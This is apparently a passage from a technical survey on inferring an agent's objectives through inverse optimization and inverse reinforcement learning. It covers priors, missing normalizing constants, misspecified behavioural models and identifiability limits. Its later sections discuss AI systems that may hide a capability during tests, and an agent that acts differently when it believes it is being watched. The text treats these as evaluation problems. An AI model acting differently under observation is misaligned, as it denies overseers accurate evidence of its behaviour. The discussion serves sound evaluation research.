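In the last column, one unit of loss is assumed to equal one unit of log-probability. All three estimates come from the same choice and differ only in how much the observer trusts the guess.

The absolute-value penalty κ|w − 0.8| behaves differently, because it falls at the constant rate κ as w approaches 0.8. If κ is below 1.5, the estimate is 0.5, the best fit to the data, and if κ is above 1.5, the estimate is exactly 0.8, the observer's guess.

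Absolute-value penalties are more often centred on zero, to favour objectives with few nonzero weights. Dong explains that the points whose coordinates have absolute values summing to a given number form a shape with corners on the axes, where all but one of the coordinates are zero, and that solutions tend to land on these corners. But if the weights are non-negative and must sum to 1, their absolute values also sum to 1, so the penalty adds the same κ to every candidate and has no effect on the estimate. With two weights, w and 1 − w, a squared penalty centred on zero is proportional to w² + (1 − w)², which is smallest at w = 0.5. It therefore acts as a prior in favour of indifference between the two objectives, which may not be intended.

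### The missing normalizing constant

The suboptimality loss is in general not a negative log-likelihood. To turn it into one, suppose the probability of an option falls exponentially with its loss ℓ:

P(x | θ) = exp(−βℓ(θ, x)) / Z(θ),

where β measures how strongly the agent avoids losses. The normalizing constant Z(θ) is the sum of exp(−βℓ(θ, x)) over all options, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The negative log-likelihood is then βℓ(θ, x) + ln Z(θ). An observer who minimizes only the loss leaves out ln Z(θ), which depends on the objective.

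Z(θ) is roughly the number of options that are nearly optimal under θ, so it is largest for agents that are close to indifferent. For the five corners of option set A with β = 2, Z(θ) is 2.75 at w = 0.5 and 1.81 at w = 0.7. Leaving Z(θ) out favours w = 0.5 over w = 0.7 by a factor of 1.52 per decision, or about 67 after ten decisions. This also explains why noisy behaviour biases the suboptimality loss towards indifference.

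Maximum-entropy IRL includes the constant, so adding a penalty to it gives the most probable objective. The same is true of the squared distance loss if each record is the agent's unique optimal decision plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size, because the constant is then the same for every θ. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, start from this noise model and compare it with one in which the agent's weights vary at random from one decision to the next. If the observer sees (3,1), the noise model gives every w between 0.5 and 1 the same likelihood, because they all predict (3,1). If the weights instead vary symmetrically around a typical direction, the likelihood is highest in the middle of the wedge, at w = 0.707, which is also the incenter.

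Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi sample from the posterior and report a region that should contain the true weights with a chosen probability. In their simulations, the regions contained the true weights about as often as that probability implies, and they shrank as the number of decisions grew. They prove that the posterior concentrates on the true weights, assuming the data identify those weights.

Choi and Kim (2011) show in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several earlier IRL methods can be written as searches for the most probable reward. They set the likelihood proportional to exp(βf), where f measures how well a reward fits the behaviour. For some of these methods, f is the demonstrator's value minus the best achievable value, which is the suboptimality loss with its sign reversed. The formula omits the normalizing constant, so these methods find the most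 probable reward only in a loose sense.

*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) defends using a loss to update a prior even when no likelihood is available. The observer multiplies the prior by exp(−ωℓ), which is ordinary Bayesian updating if the loss is a negative log-likelihood. *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification* (2021) points out that for other losses, this factor need not correspond to any well-defined likelihood. The observer also has to choose ω, which *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes as a learning rate that sets how much the data count. This is the same problem as choosing κ, since only the ratio of ω to κ affects which objective is most probable.

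*A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) puts a regularizer in the forward problem instead. The agent maximizes θ·x − λΩ(x). Because Ω is strongly convex, the agent always has a single best decision. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary suboptimality loss. This regularizer is an assumption about how the agent behaves, not about what it values. For example, if Ω is half the sum of the squared hours, an agent with no binding limits divides its time in proportion to its weights. The choice (2, 1.5) would then mean that goal 1 has 57% of the total weight.

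### "Uniform" depends on the scale

An observer without a guess may want to treat all the remaining objectives as equally likely, but the resulting estimate depends on how the observer measures them. The driver who took the ring road values time at between €6 and €24 an hour. If every value in this range is equally likely, the average is €15 an hour. Measured in minutes per euro, the same range runs from 2.5 to 10. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 6.25, which is €9.60 an hour.

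The difference affects what an assistant should do. The new bridge saves twenty minutes for €5, so it is worth taking if the driver values time at more than €15 an hour. The probability that the driver does is 50% under the first prior and 20% under the second.

The same thing happens with the choice (3,1), which leaves w between 0.5 and 1. If w is uniform over this range, its mean is 0.75. If the angle of the weight vector is uniform between 0° and 45°, its centre is 22.5°, or w = 0.707. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi consider a uniform distribution over directions natural, because scaling all the weights equally changes nothing. But directions depend on units too. If the observer records goal 2 in minutes and goal 1 in hours, the centre of the range of angles corresponds to w = 0.667.

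With many weights, a uniform prior can be a strong assumption. Suppose all sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1 are equally likely. With ten weights, the probability that one of them exceeds one half is about 2%. With 100 weights, it is less than one in 10²⁷. An observer who used this prior to study an AI system would almost rule out in advance that the system cares mainly about one thing.

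### Unique and stable, but not necessarily true

After the choice (3,1), the suboptimality loss is zero for every w from 0.5 to 1. Sakaue and colleagues note that this loss is convex but not strongly convex. Adding a strictly convex penalty makes the total strictly convex, meaning that its graph lies strictly below the straight line between any two of its points. Only one set of weights then minimizes the total, because if two tied, their midpoint would have a lower total. This argument fails if the observer requires the weight vector to have length 1, because the midpoint of two such vectors is shorter than 1 and so is not allowed.

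Strong convexity also makes the estimate stable. A strongly convex function curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. The penalty κ(w − 0.8)² has a second derivative of 2κ, so if an error in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most ε, the estimate moves by at most ε/(2κ). The table applies this bound to the recording errors from the section on inverse linear programming, with κ = 5.

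| Recorded choice | Without a penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the correct record | w from 0.5 to 1 | 0.80 |
| (2.9, 1.1) | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| (3, 0.9) | 1 | 0.81 |
| (2.9, 1) | zero objective only | 0.79 |

The first column of results comes from requiring an exact fit, and the second from minimizing loss plus penalty.

The distance loss is not convex, so the penalty affects it differently. For the choice (2, 1.5), the distance loss is 0.354 at w = 0.5 and 1.118 for every larger w. With the same penalty, the estimate is 0.5 if κ is below about 8.5 and 0.8 if κ is higher. At the threshold, both values have the same penalized loss, so a tiny change in the data can switch the estimate from one to the other.

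With a convex loss, a suitable penalty can therefore satisfy all three of Hadamard's conditions, but those conditions do not require the estimate to be accurate. If the agent's true w is 0.55, every estimate in the last column of the table is wrong by about 0.25. Always reporting 0.8, regardless of the data, would be even more stable and have about the same error.

### When behaviour cannot correct the prior

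Suppose one observer guesses that w is 0.8 and another guesses 0.6, and both see the agent choose (3,1) from option set A every day for a year. Both guesses explain every choice perfectly, so neither observer has reason to change. A full posterior has the same limitation, because it keeps the exact shape of the prior between 0.5 and 1. The agent then chooses (1,4) from option set B. This choice requires w to be at most 0.667, so the first observer moves to 0.667 and the second stays at 0.6.

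In sequential problems, potential shaping leaves much more for the prior to determine. The warehouse robot discussed earlier wanted either to charge or to keep to its routine. Suppose it errs occasionally, and the observer has used the errors to measure what it loses by staying at the shelf (0.9) and by leaving the dock (1.9). Both the charging reward and the shaped reward fit these measurements exactly. The absolute values of the rewards sum to 1 for the charging reward and 2.8 for the shaped one, and no other reward that fits has a sum as low as 1. An absolute-value penalty therefore selects the charging reward. If someone had built the robot to keep to its routine, the observer would see the same behaviour and wrongly infer the charging reward.

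### Inventory costs from a misinformed expert

Junca and Leiva test a prior guess in Markov decision processes where the demonstrator may be suboptimal. Their method assigns a cost c to every action in every state by minimizing

α‖c − ĉ‖² + (the expert's expected cost − the lowest achievable expected cost),

where ĉ is the prior guess and both expected costs are calculated under c. The part in brackets is the suboptimality loss for policies, and α plays the role of κ. If the expert is optimal and the observer insists on an exact fit, the method returns the point in the inverse-feasible set closest to the guess. The problem is convex, and solving it also gives a policy that is optimal under the estimated costs. They insist that the guess come from outside the demonstrations, for example from market prices. A guess derived only from the expert's behaviour would already explain that behaviour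 and add nothing.

In the main example, a shop can hold up to 15 units of a product, and demand averages 10 units per period. Ordering a unit costs 3, holding one costs 0.5, and selling one brings in 15. The best policy restocks to 14 units. The simulated expert behaves as if ordering a unit cost 5 and holding one cost 8, so it keeps less stock. The results below use α = 0.1.

| | Ordering cost | Holding cost | Sale price |
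|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Values the expert acted on | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Estimate | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The learned policy matched the best one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. The estimated costs are less impressive. The ordering cost and the sale price moved closer to their true values, but the holding cost moved further away, and the total absolute error fell only from 3.5 to 3.1. These three parameters summarize the method's output, which is a separate cost for each combination of stock level and order. Junca and Leiva fitted the parameters to those costs afterwards.

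Whether the holding cost moved in the wrong direction depends on what the observer wants to know. An assistant that will run the shop needs the true costs, and the expert's mistaken belief about holding costs misled the method. An observer who wants to know what the expert was pursuing needs the second row of the table, and a guess that corrects an expert's mistakes can also hide an unexpected objective from that observer. Measured against the second row, the total error was 8 for the guess and 8.2 for the estimate, so the method learned almost nothing about the expert's own objective.

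Junca and Leiva then tested wrong guesses with an optimal expert. They kept α at 0.1 and added random errors of up to 100% to each of the guess's three parameters. The larger the errors, the further the learned costs were from the truth, so even perfect demonstrations did not correct a bad guess. In another test, they used the misinformed expert but gave the method the true costs as its guess. Increasing α from 0 to 0.5 then brought the learned costs closer to the truth, and the learned policy did better than the expert throughout this range.

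Junca and Leiva also compared their method, without the penalty, with a version that allowed only mixtures of three known cost features. The true costs are such a mixture, so the restriction was correct, and the calculation converged faster. But the restricted version's policies did worse as the number of stock levels grew. Junca and Leiva suggest that it may have been too rigid to adapt to the random errors of the solution algorithm. A correct prior therefore does not guarantee a better result when the computation is approximate.

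In a grid with obstacles and goals, the guess included a random half of each and set every other cost to zero. A moderate α gave cost maps that showed the main obstacles more clearly. If α was too large, the method could ignore obstacles that were missing from the guess and that the expert had rarely encountered. With α at 0.001 or 0.005, the learned policy was almost the same as with no penalty, although the learned costs were closer to the true ones.

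The last result shows why α is hard to choose. An observer can usually set such a parameter by cross-validation, which compares predictions of behaviour, but this cannot identify the right costs if different values of α lead to different costs and nearly the same behaviour. Junca and Leiva leave a criterion for choosing α as an open problem.

### Keeping the whole posterior

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that typical behaviour contains too little information to identify a single reward function, so the observer should assign a probability to each one. They use the Boltzmann model for the likelihood. For the prior, they suggest a uniform distribution if the observer has no information, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution if most states should have negligible rewards, and a Beta distribution if a few goal states should have high rewards and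 the rest low ones. They also prove that when the observer knows the complete optimal policy, Ng and Russell's program returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. Qiao and Beling (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, also look for the most probable reward function, and derive a convex quadratic program for finite problems.

The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with a random walk. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change to the reward and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the new reward's posterior probability to the current reward's. The posterior's normalizing constant cancels in this ratio. The algorithm stores the current optimal policy, which usually needs only a small update after each change.

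They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrations came from two agents, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Even with a uniform prior, the estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's program and led to better policies. In simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar states did better still. For example, the lock on the door no longer matters once the player has the treasure, so states that differ only in whether the door is locked should have similar rewards.

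An assistant that chooses the policy with the best average value over the posterior needs only the mean reward. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The full distribution becomes useful when the assistant can ask questions, choose further tests or avoid risks.

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean may not explain the behaviour. In their example, an agent moves along a chain of five states. One action usually moves it to the right, and the other returns it to the left end. The true reward is 1 at the right end and 0.1 at the left end, and the agent always tries to move right. Under the posterior mean, the best action at the left end is to stay there, while the most probable reward gives the correct policy. The rewards that make a policy optimal form a convex set, so their average also makes it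 optimal. But the Boltzmann likelihood allows for mistakes, so the posterior gives some probability to rewards outside this set, which can pull the mean out of it. The failure is therefore partly due to the likelihood allowing for mistakes that this agent never made.

In their larger experiments, Choi and Kim compare the estimated weights with the true weights, and the learned policy's value with the true policy's value. The table shows the results for a 24-by-24 grid with 36 weights, where they drew the true weights from a Gaussian centred on zero.

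| Method | Prior | Distance from the true weights | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reward, Boltzmann likelihood | uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Most probable reward, Boltzmann likelihood | the true Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | uniform | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Maximum-margin planning | Gaussian | 0.85 | 10.74 |

The correct prior brought the estimated weights much closer to the true weights, but the policy did not improve. Some of this improvement in the weights comes from shrinkage alone, since the true weights were clustered around zero and a Gaussian prior pulls every estimate toward zero. Maximum-margin planning, which searches for a reward that separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives, came almost as close to the true weights but produced by far the worst policy. Choi and Kim attribute this to the small amount of training data. An observer therefore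 cannot use distance from the true weights as a substitute for regret.

In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) apply the Bayesian approach to language models. They train a model to output a mean and a standard deviation for the reward of each partial text. The training objective favors distributions that fit human demonstrations or preferences and penalizes those that differ from the prior. This penalty regularizes a whole distribution of rewards instead of a single estimate.

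### A stated reward as evidence

A developer's written reward is an obvious prior guess, but a squared penalty would treat every number in it as roughly correct. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the written reward as evidence about what the developer wants. It assumes the developer had a particular training environment in mind and probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there.

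"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a developer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map has dirt and grass but no lava, so the developer never thinks to penalize lava. If the observer penalizes squared distance from the written reward, the estimated weight on lava stays at zero. But any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training map, so the written reward contains no evidence about it. Inverse reward design therefore keeps the full prior uncertainty about that weight.

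Formally, if w is the true reward and w̃ the written one, then

P(w̃ | w) is proportional to exp(β × the true value, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

where β measures how good the developer is at designing rewards. The normalizing constant again depends on the true reward. It adds up this expression over every reward the developer could have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling possible written rewards or by borrowing the constant from maximum-entropy IRL. The second approximation amounts to running IRL as if the developer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training.

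A robot with a posterior over reward weights may still cross lava. Suppose a shortcut across one lava square adds 0.5 to the reward by shortening the trip, and the posterior for the lava weight is uniform between −1 and 1. The mean weight is zero, so a robot that maximizes the average reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward among a set of samples from the posterior. If one sample has a lava weight near −1, crossing the lava loses more reward than the shorter trip adds, so the robot avoids the shortcut.

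In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed on new terrain, because the posterior gave no extra weight to the sensor used in the written reward. The method still helped when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. It did worse when the robot first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. Because these classes are a nonlinear function of the raw measurements, it was harder to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned on the classified map, and harder to infer the uncertainty about that reward.

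Worst-case planning depends on an arbitrary zero point, much as a uniform prior depends on the choice of scale. If the features of one option are all set to zero, its reward is zero under every possible objective. A robot that plans for the worst case will choose that option over a single alternative unless the alternative has a positive reward under every objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a reference point, and the average features of the training behaviour worked best in their tests. They point out that a cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something good like a pot of gold. They expect that asking the developer further questions will be important.

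The method can also fail because of its prior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, allows any set of possible true rewards, as long as the observer has a prior over the set and can approximate the posterior. But the set has to contain something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of these three values probably cannot express what the developer wants, so the prior would leave out the true reward.

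## When the observer is wrong about the agent

Random errors average out as records accumulate, but a false assumption about the agent doesn't.

### Options the agent never had

Suppose the agent in option set A can't spend more than one hour on goal 2, and the observer doesn't know this. The agent chooses (3,1). It has spent as much time on each goal as it can, so the choice is optimal for every w from 0 to 1. The observer thinks (1,3) was also possible and concludes that w is at least 0.5.

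Suppose the true w is 0.2. In option set B, the same agent chooses (2.5, 1). The observer believes the agent could have spent four hours on goal 2, so it places the choice partway along an edge, where it would be optimal only if w = 0.667. The first choice would also be optimal at that value. The observer now has two consistent observations, a single estimate and a loss of zero, but the estimate is more than three times the true value. If an assistant without the agent's limit uses this estimate in option set A, it chooses (3,1), which is worth 1.4 to the agent, when (1,3) would have been worth 2.6.

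*Deciding When to Decide* (2026) points out that decisions from new environments can shrink the inverse-feasible set but never enlarge it. Here the first choice excluded the true weights, so no later choice can bring them back.

The same problem comes up whenever an AI system doesn't do something. Suppose a system never breaks into other computers during tests. It may have no interest in doing so, or it may lack the skill. An observer who wrongly assumes it has the skill will mistake inability for a preference, and a later version with the skill may behave differently. The opposite mistake, assuming the system lacks a skill it has, throws away evidence about what it is pursuing. One break-in would prove that the system has the skill, but tests without a break-in can't prove that it doesn't, however many are run. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*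 (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic in some cases.

### Learning the feasible set

An observer who doubts the assumed limits can try to learn them. For linear problems, Chan and colleagues note, researchers generally estimate either the objective or the constraints and take the other as given. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, assume a known linear objective and learn the feasible set. They start with a simple shape Z, such as a triangle or a box, and look for a matrix A and a vector b that stretch, rotate and shift it into place:

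x = Az + b, for z in Z.

Both A and b can depend on the agent's circumstances, such as current prices. The ordinary suboptimality loss doesn't work here because a decision outside a candidate feasible set can score better than anything inside it. Ren and colleagues therefore penalize how far the decision lies outside the set and how far it falls short of the set's best option. A and z are both unknown, and their product makes the problem nonconvex, so the algorithm improves one while holding the other fixed. If the set can only move and change size, the problem becomes convex.

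One test used a simulated power system with five regions and three power plants. The task was to work out which regions had transmission lines between them from 100 records of the plants' output, given the production costs, the demand and the capacity of each line. The method took 23.5 seconds, compared with an estimated 45 minutes for checking all 1,024 possible networks. The network it found matched every record exactly but had four lines, while the network that produced the data had five.

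So the constraints can remain ambiguous even when the observer knows the objective, and the ambiguity is much worse when both are unknown. *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (2018) points out that an observer who can choose the constraints freely can always make the observed decision exactly optimal. Its method then picks the constraints closest to a prior estimate, just as Ahuja and Orlin picked the closest objective. If the agent might have been unable to spend more time on goal 2, the choice (3,1) is consistent with every w from 0 to 1. In the extreme case, the agent has only one option, and its choice is consistent with any objective.

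### A planner and a reward

Even an observer who knows all the agent's options needs a behavioural model, and might hope to learn that from behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is impossible without further assumptions. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, and it includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same one. For example, the warehouse robot goes to the dock and stays there, and all these pairs explain why:

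| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| picks the best actions in the long run | 1 for each step spent charging |
| picks the worst actions in the long run | −1 for each step spent charging |
| picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else |
| follows a fixed routine and ignores the reward | zero everywhere, or anything else |

More observations don't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

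For any reward R that fits, −R fits too. Whatever an assistant does, its regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst values achievable under R, so at least one of these regrets is half the gap or more. For the robot, the gap is 9, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 4.5.

Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out the ones that look silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Given the policy, either of the last two pairs in the table takes only a few more lines of code, so both are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so a pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

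They also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the policy, because it has to specify how irrational each decision is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to separate the bias from the preference in every such price. The policy alone doesn't determine which pair is reasonable, because people's judgements about rationality differ between cultures, and their judgements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

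The rest depends on the programming language, since the true pair would be the simplest in a language with a one-character command for it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which basic operations, such as finding the highest reward or changing a sign, take little code. Ordinary languages meet this condition, and nobody could design a language to favour the true pair without already knowing it. A better objection is that pairs close to the minimum can still differ greatly in probability. If every extra bit of program halves the prior probability, a ten-bit difference changes it by a factor of about a thousand. Simplicity could then strongly favour one pair, but which one would depend on details of the language that have nothing to do with the agent.

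Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Penalizing only complex rewards favours the planner that ignores its reward, and penalizing only complex planners favours the one that plans only one step ahead.

The argument is less troubling for a program that searches for ways to reach a goal written in its code. The shortest description of its policy may consist of the search and the goal. A planner that ignores its reward would be almost as short, but its code would contain the same search and goal. Someone who could read the code would find the objective, even though the formal argument counts it as part of the planner.

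### Evidence for one split over another

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that values are unknowable. People routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a minimal set of them, with enough data, would determine the rest. The assumption that an agent is more likely to take better actions is enough to rule out the robot that hates charging. But weak assumptions leave many rewards possible, and stronger ones are more likely to be false.

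Evidence from inside the agent can also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand. Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites here. An observer who could see her algorithm could tell which reward she has, because the algorithm estimates her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. But the observer would have to know what each part of the algorithm represents. Developers can inspect every parameter of an AI system, which nobody can do with a brain, but this doesn't tell them what the parameters represent.

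Observers can also study an agent on tasks where they already know its goal, model the mistakes it makes, and use that model to infer its goals on other tasks. This assumes that the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. An AI system poses a further problem because it may not have adopted the goal of any task that developers gave it.

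### How wrong a behavioural model can be

Most observers start with a behavioural model that they hope is roughly right. Skalse and Abate work out which errors in three common models still let an observer infer an acceptable reward. Their observer has unlimited data but assumes one model while the agent follows another. Their stricter standard requires every reward the observer might infer to rank all policies as the true reward does, while the weaker one requires only that each has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

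| Assumed model | Errors that leave the ranking correct | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann choice | a wrong temperature | any rule that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum entropy | a wrong temperature | no simple description |

A wrong temperature does little harm because it only rescales the reward. For maximum-entropy agents, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the scaling factor as the agent's inverse temperature divided by the one the observer assumed. A wrong assumption does more harm under the model of exact optimality. Skalse and Abate assume that an optimal agent chooses equally often among equally good actions, so each policy reveals one set of best actions. If the agent follows any other rule, the observer will get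 that set wrong for at least one reward.

More data can correct some errors. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), the agent is itself still learning which of several options pays best. When the observer misjudged the agent's initial uncertainty, the errors were largest early on and generally shrank with more observations. Assuming the wrong choice rule also produced errors, whichever of two rules the agent followed. The output may give no sign of such errors because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, a wrong behavioural model can still lead to a well-defined reward, which may not be the agent's own.

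### A discount factor of 0.89

The discount factor and the transition probabilities are part of the behavioural model too, and tiny errors in them can have large effects. Suppose the warehouse robot's discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.89. The observer has measured the penalties p(s,a) from the robot's occasional mistakes, and can infer any reward of the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − 0.89V(s′) − p(s,a),

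where s′ is the state that the action leads to, and V can be any function. Now an assistant plans with this reward and the correct factor of 0.9. The part V(s) − 0.9V(s′) is potential shaping and has no effect, which leaves

0.01V(s′) − p(s,a).

The assistant therefore gets a bonus for reaching states where V is large. If V is 1,000 at the shelf and 0 at the dock, the bonus at the shelf is 10 per step, so the assistant keeps the robot there and never charges it.

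A similar problem arises when the observer is wrong about transition probabilities and the reward depends on how an action turns out. Suppose an action succeeds 98% of the time but the observer assumes 99%. A reward of 100 for success and −9,900 for failure averages zero at 99%, so adding it to the inferred reward wouldn't change the behaviour the observer predicts. At the true rate of 98%, it averages −100.

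Skalse and Abate prove that all three models have this weakness, however small the error. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank policies the same way and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. If the observer is at all wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within even 0.5 of the true one. They also note that it can be hard to establish afterwards which discount factor produced a policy.

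These are worst-case results and don't imply that a typical algorithm would return such a strange reward. In the robot example, requiring every reward to lie between −1 and 1 would rule out the V of 1,000. Skalse and Abate show that restrictions can help if they are true of the agent. For instance, if rewards depend only on the state and the action, the transition example can't arise. But they prove that a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward when the agent's preferences are so weak that it acts almost at random. Fixing the size of the reward doesn't prevent this, because a shaping term with no effect on behaviour can make up nearly all of the reward. In practice the errors may be more gradual. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced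 them.

Even if the observer has the right probabilities, the agent may be acting on false ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an AI system's world model as only partly identifiable by the observer. It aims to find the set of actions the system might take, given that uncertainty, without describing every world model that fits its behaviour.

### The unused gym membership

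Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, describes people better than discounting by a constant factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30 and going home 0. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

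A resolute agent sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and doesn't buy. Suppose an observer watches the naive agent but assumes that it is optimal and discounts exponentially. If going home is worth zero, the observer must infer that buying a membership the agent never uses is worth at least zero. An assistant with that estimate would see no reason to stop the agent from buying another.

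Behaviour can be ambiguous even when the observer knows the correct form of discounting. Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of all three agents and prove that, in nearly every environment, other rewards would produce the same behaviour but have different optimal policies under exponential discounting. With k = 1, this holds for every discount factor except 0.5. An assistant designed to help people follow a consistent long-term plan therefore couldn't work out the right plan from their behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the observer assumes the wrong form of discounting.

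### Suboptimality losses under wrong assumptions

These theorems are about behavioural models, so they apply to inverse optimization whenever it uses the same models. A single decision has no discount factor or transition probabilities, but in the linear program for policies, both appear in the equations that the visit frequencies must satisfy. An observer who gets them wrong has the wrong feasible set, like the observer who thought the agent could spend three hours on goal 2.

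The suboptimality loss allows for an imperfect fit, but minimizing it still selects the wrong weights here. At the true w of 0.2, the choice (3,1) seems to fall short by 1.2, because the observer thinks (1,3) was available. At w = 0.667, the loss is zero. The bounded rationality loss would keep the true weights if the tolerance were at least 1.2. But the smallest tolerance that fits the data is zero, so the observer would have no reason from the records to choose one that large.

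Chan, Lee and Terekhov similarly found, in a production-planning example, that one model fit the data extremely well but its estimated costs were far from the true ones. Inverse optimization at least requires the observer to write down the feasible set, so someone who knows the agent better can check it.

### Features nobody listed

Suppose the driver who took the ring road values a minute at only 5 cents but values the view from that road at €3. Counting only time and tolls, the country road costs €3, the ring road €4 and the motorway €7.50. The view brings the ring road down to €1. The observer hasn't listed the view as a feature and infers, as before, that a minute is worth between 10 and 40 cents.

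Now a tunnel opens that saves twenty minutes over the ring road for an extra €1.50. Every value in the observer's range implies that the driver should take it. But the driver would lose €3.50 a trip by doing so, 50 cents on time and tolls and €3 on the view. Reporting the whole inverse-feasible set doesn't help, because the true value isn't in it.

The observer might not discover the mistake on a foggy day. Without the view, the driver takes the country road, which implies that a minute is worth at most 10 cents. The observer combines this with the earlier range and concludes that a minute is worth exactly 10 cents and that the driver is indifferent between the two roads. The choices would be inconsistent only if something else also changed. For example, if the ring road's toll fell to €1.50 on a foggy day, the driver would still take the country road. A minute could then be worth at most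 7.5 cents, and no value would fit all the choices.

Skalse and Abate cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that, under certain assumptions, optimizing a reward that omits some relevant features can lead to a policy that is arbitrarily bad by the full reward. The risk is greater with an AI system, which may respond to features that no person would think to list.

### Agents that know someone is watching

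Observers can easily leave their own presence out of the features they model. Armstrong and Mindermann represent something similar in their study of assistants that manipulate people. They add a variable to the state that is always 0 or always 1 and affects only what the person does. The person follows one policy when it is 0 and another when it is 1. The person may want different things in the two cases, or may want the same thing in both while somebody overrides their behaviour in one. If the variable instead represents whether anyone is watching, the observer sees only one of the two policies and has to guess the other.

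An agent can behave like this with a single objective. Suppose the agent with w = 0.2 can choose anything in option set A, but expects a penalty worth 2 if anyone sees it spend more than an hour on goal 2. It chooses (1,3) when nobody is watching, but (3,1) when watched, because the penalty reduces the value of (1,3) from 2.6 to 0.6, and (3,1) is worth 1.4. An observer would see the same choice of (3,1) from an agent that couldn't spend more time on goal 2, or from one that preferred goal 1.

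Statistical guarantees for new decisions don't cover an agent that acts differently when it thinks it is being watched, because every recorded decision was observed. To learn how the agent acts when it thinks nobody is watching, the observer has to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use or change what the agent believes about being watched, as some tests on language models try to do. Even then, an agent that behaves the same way in the conditions meant to seem watched and unwatched may suspect a test in both.

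## Attempts to infer the objectives of AI systems

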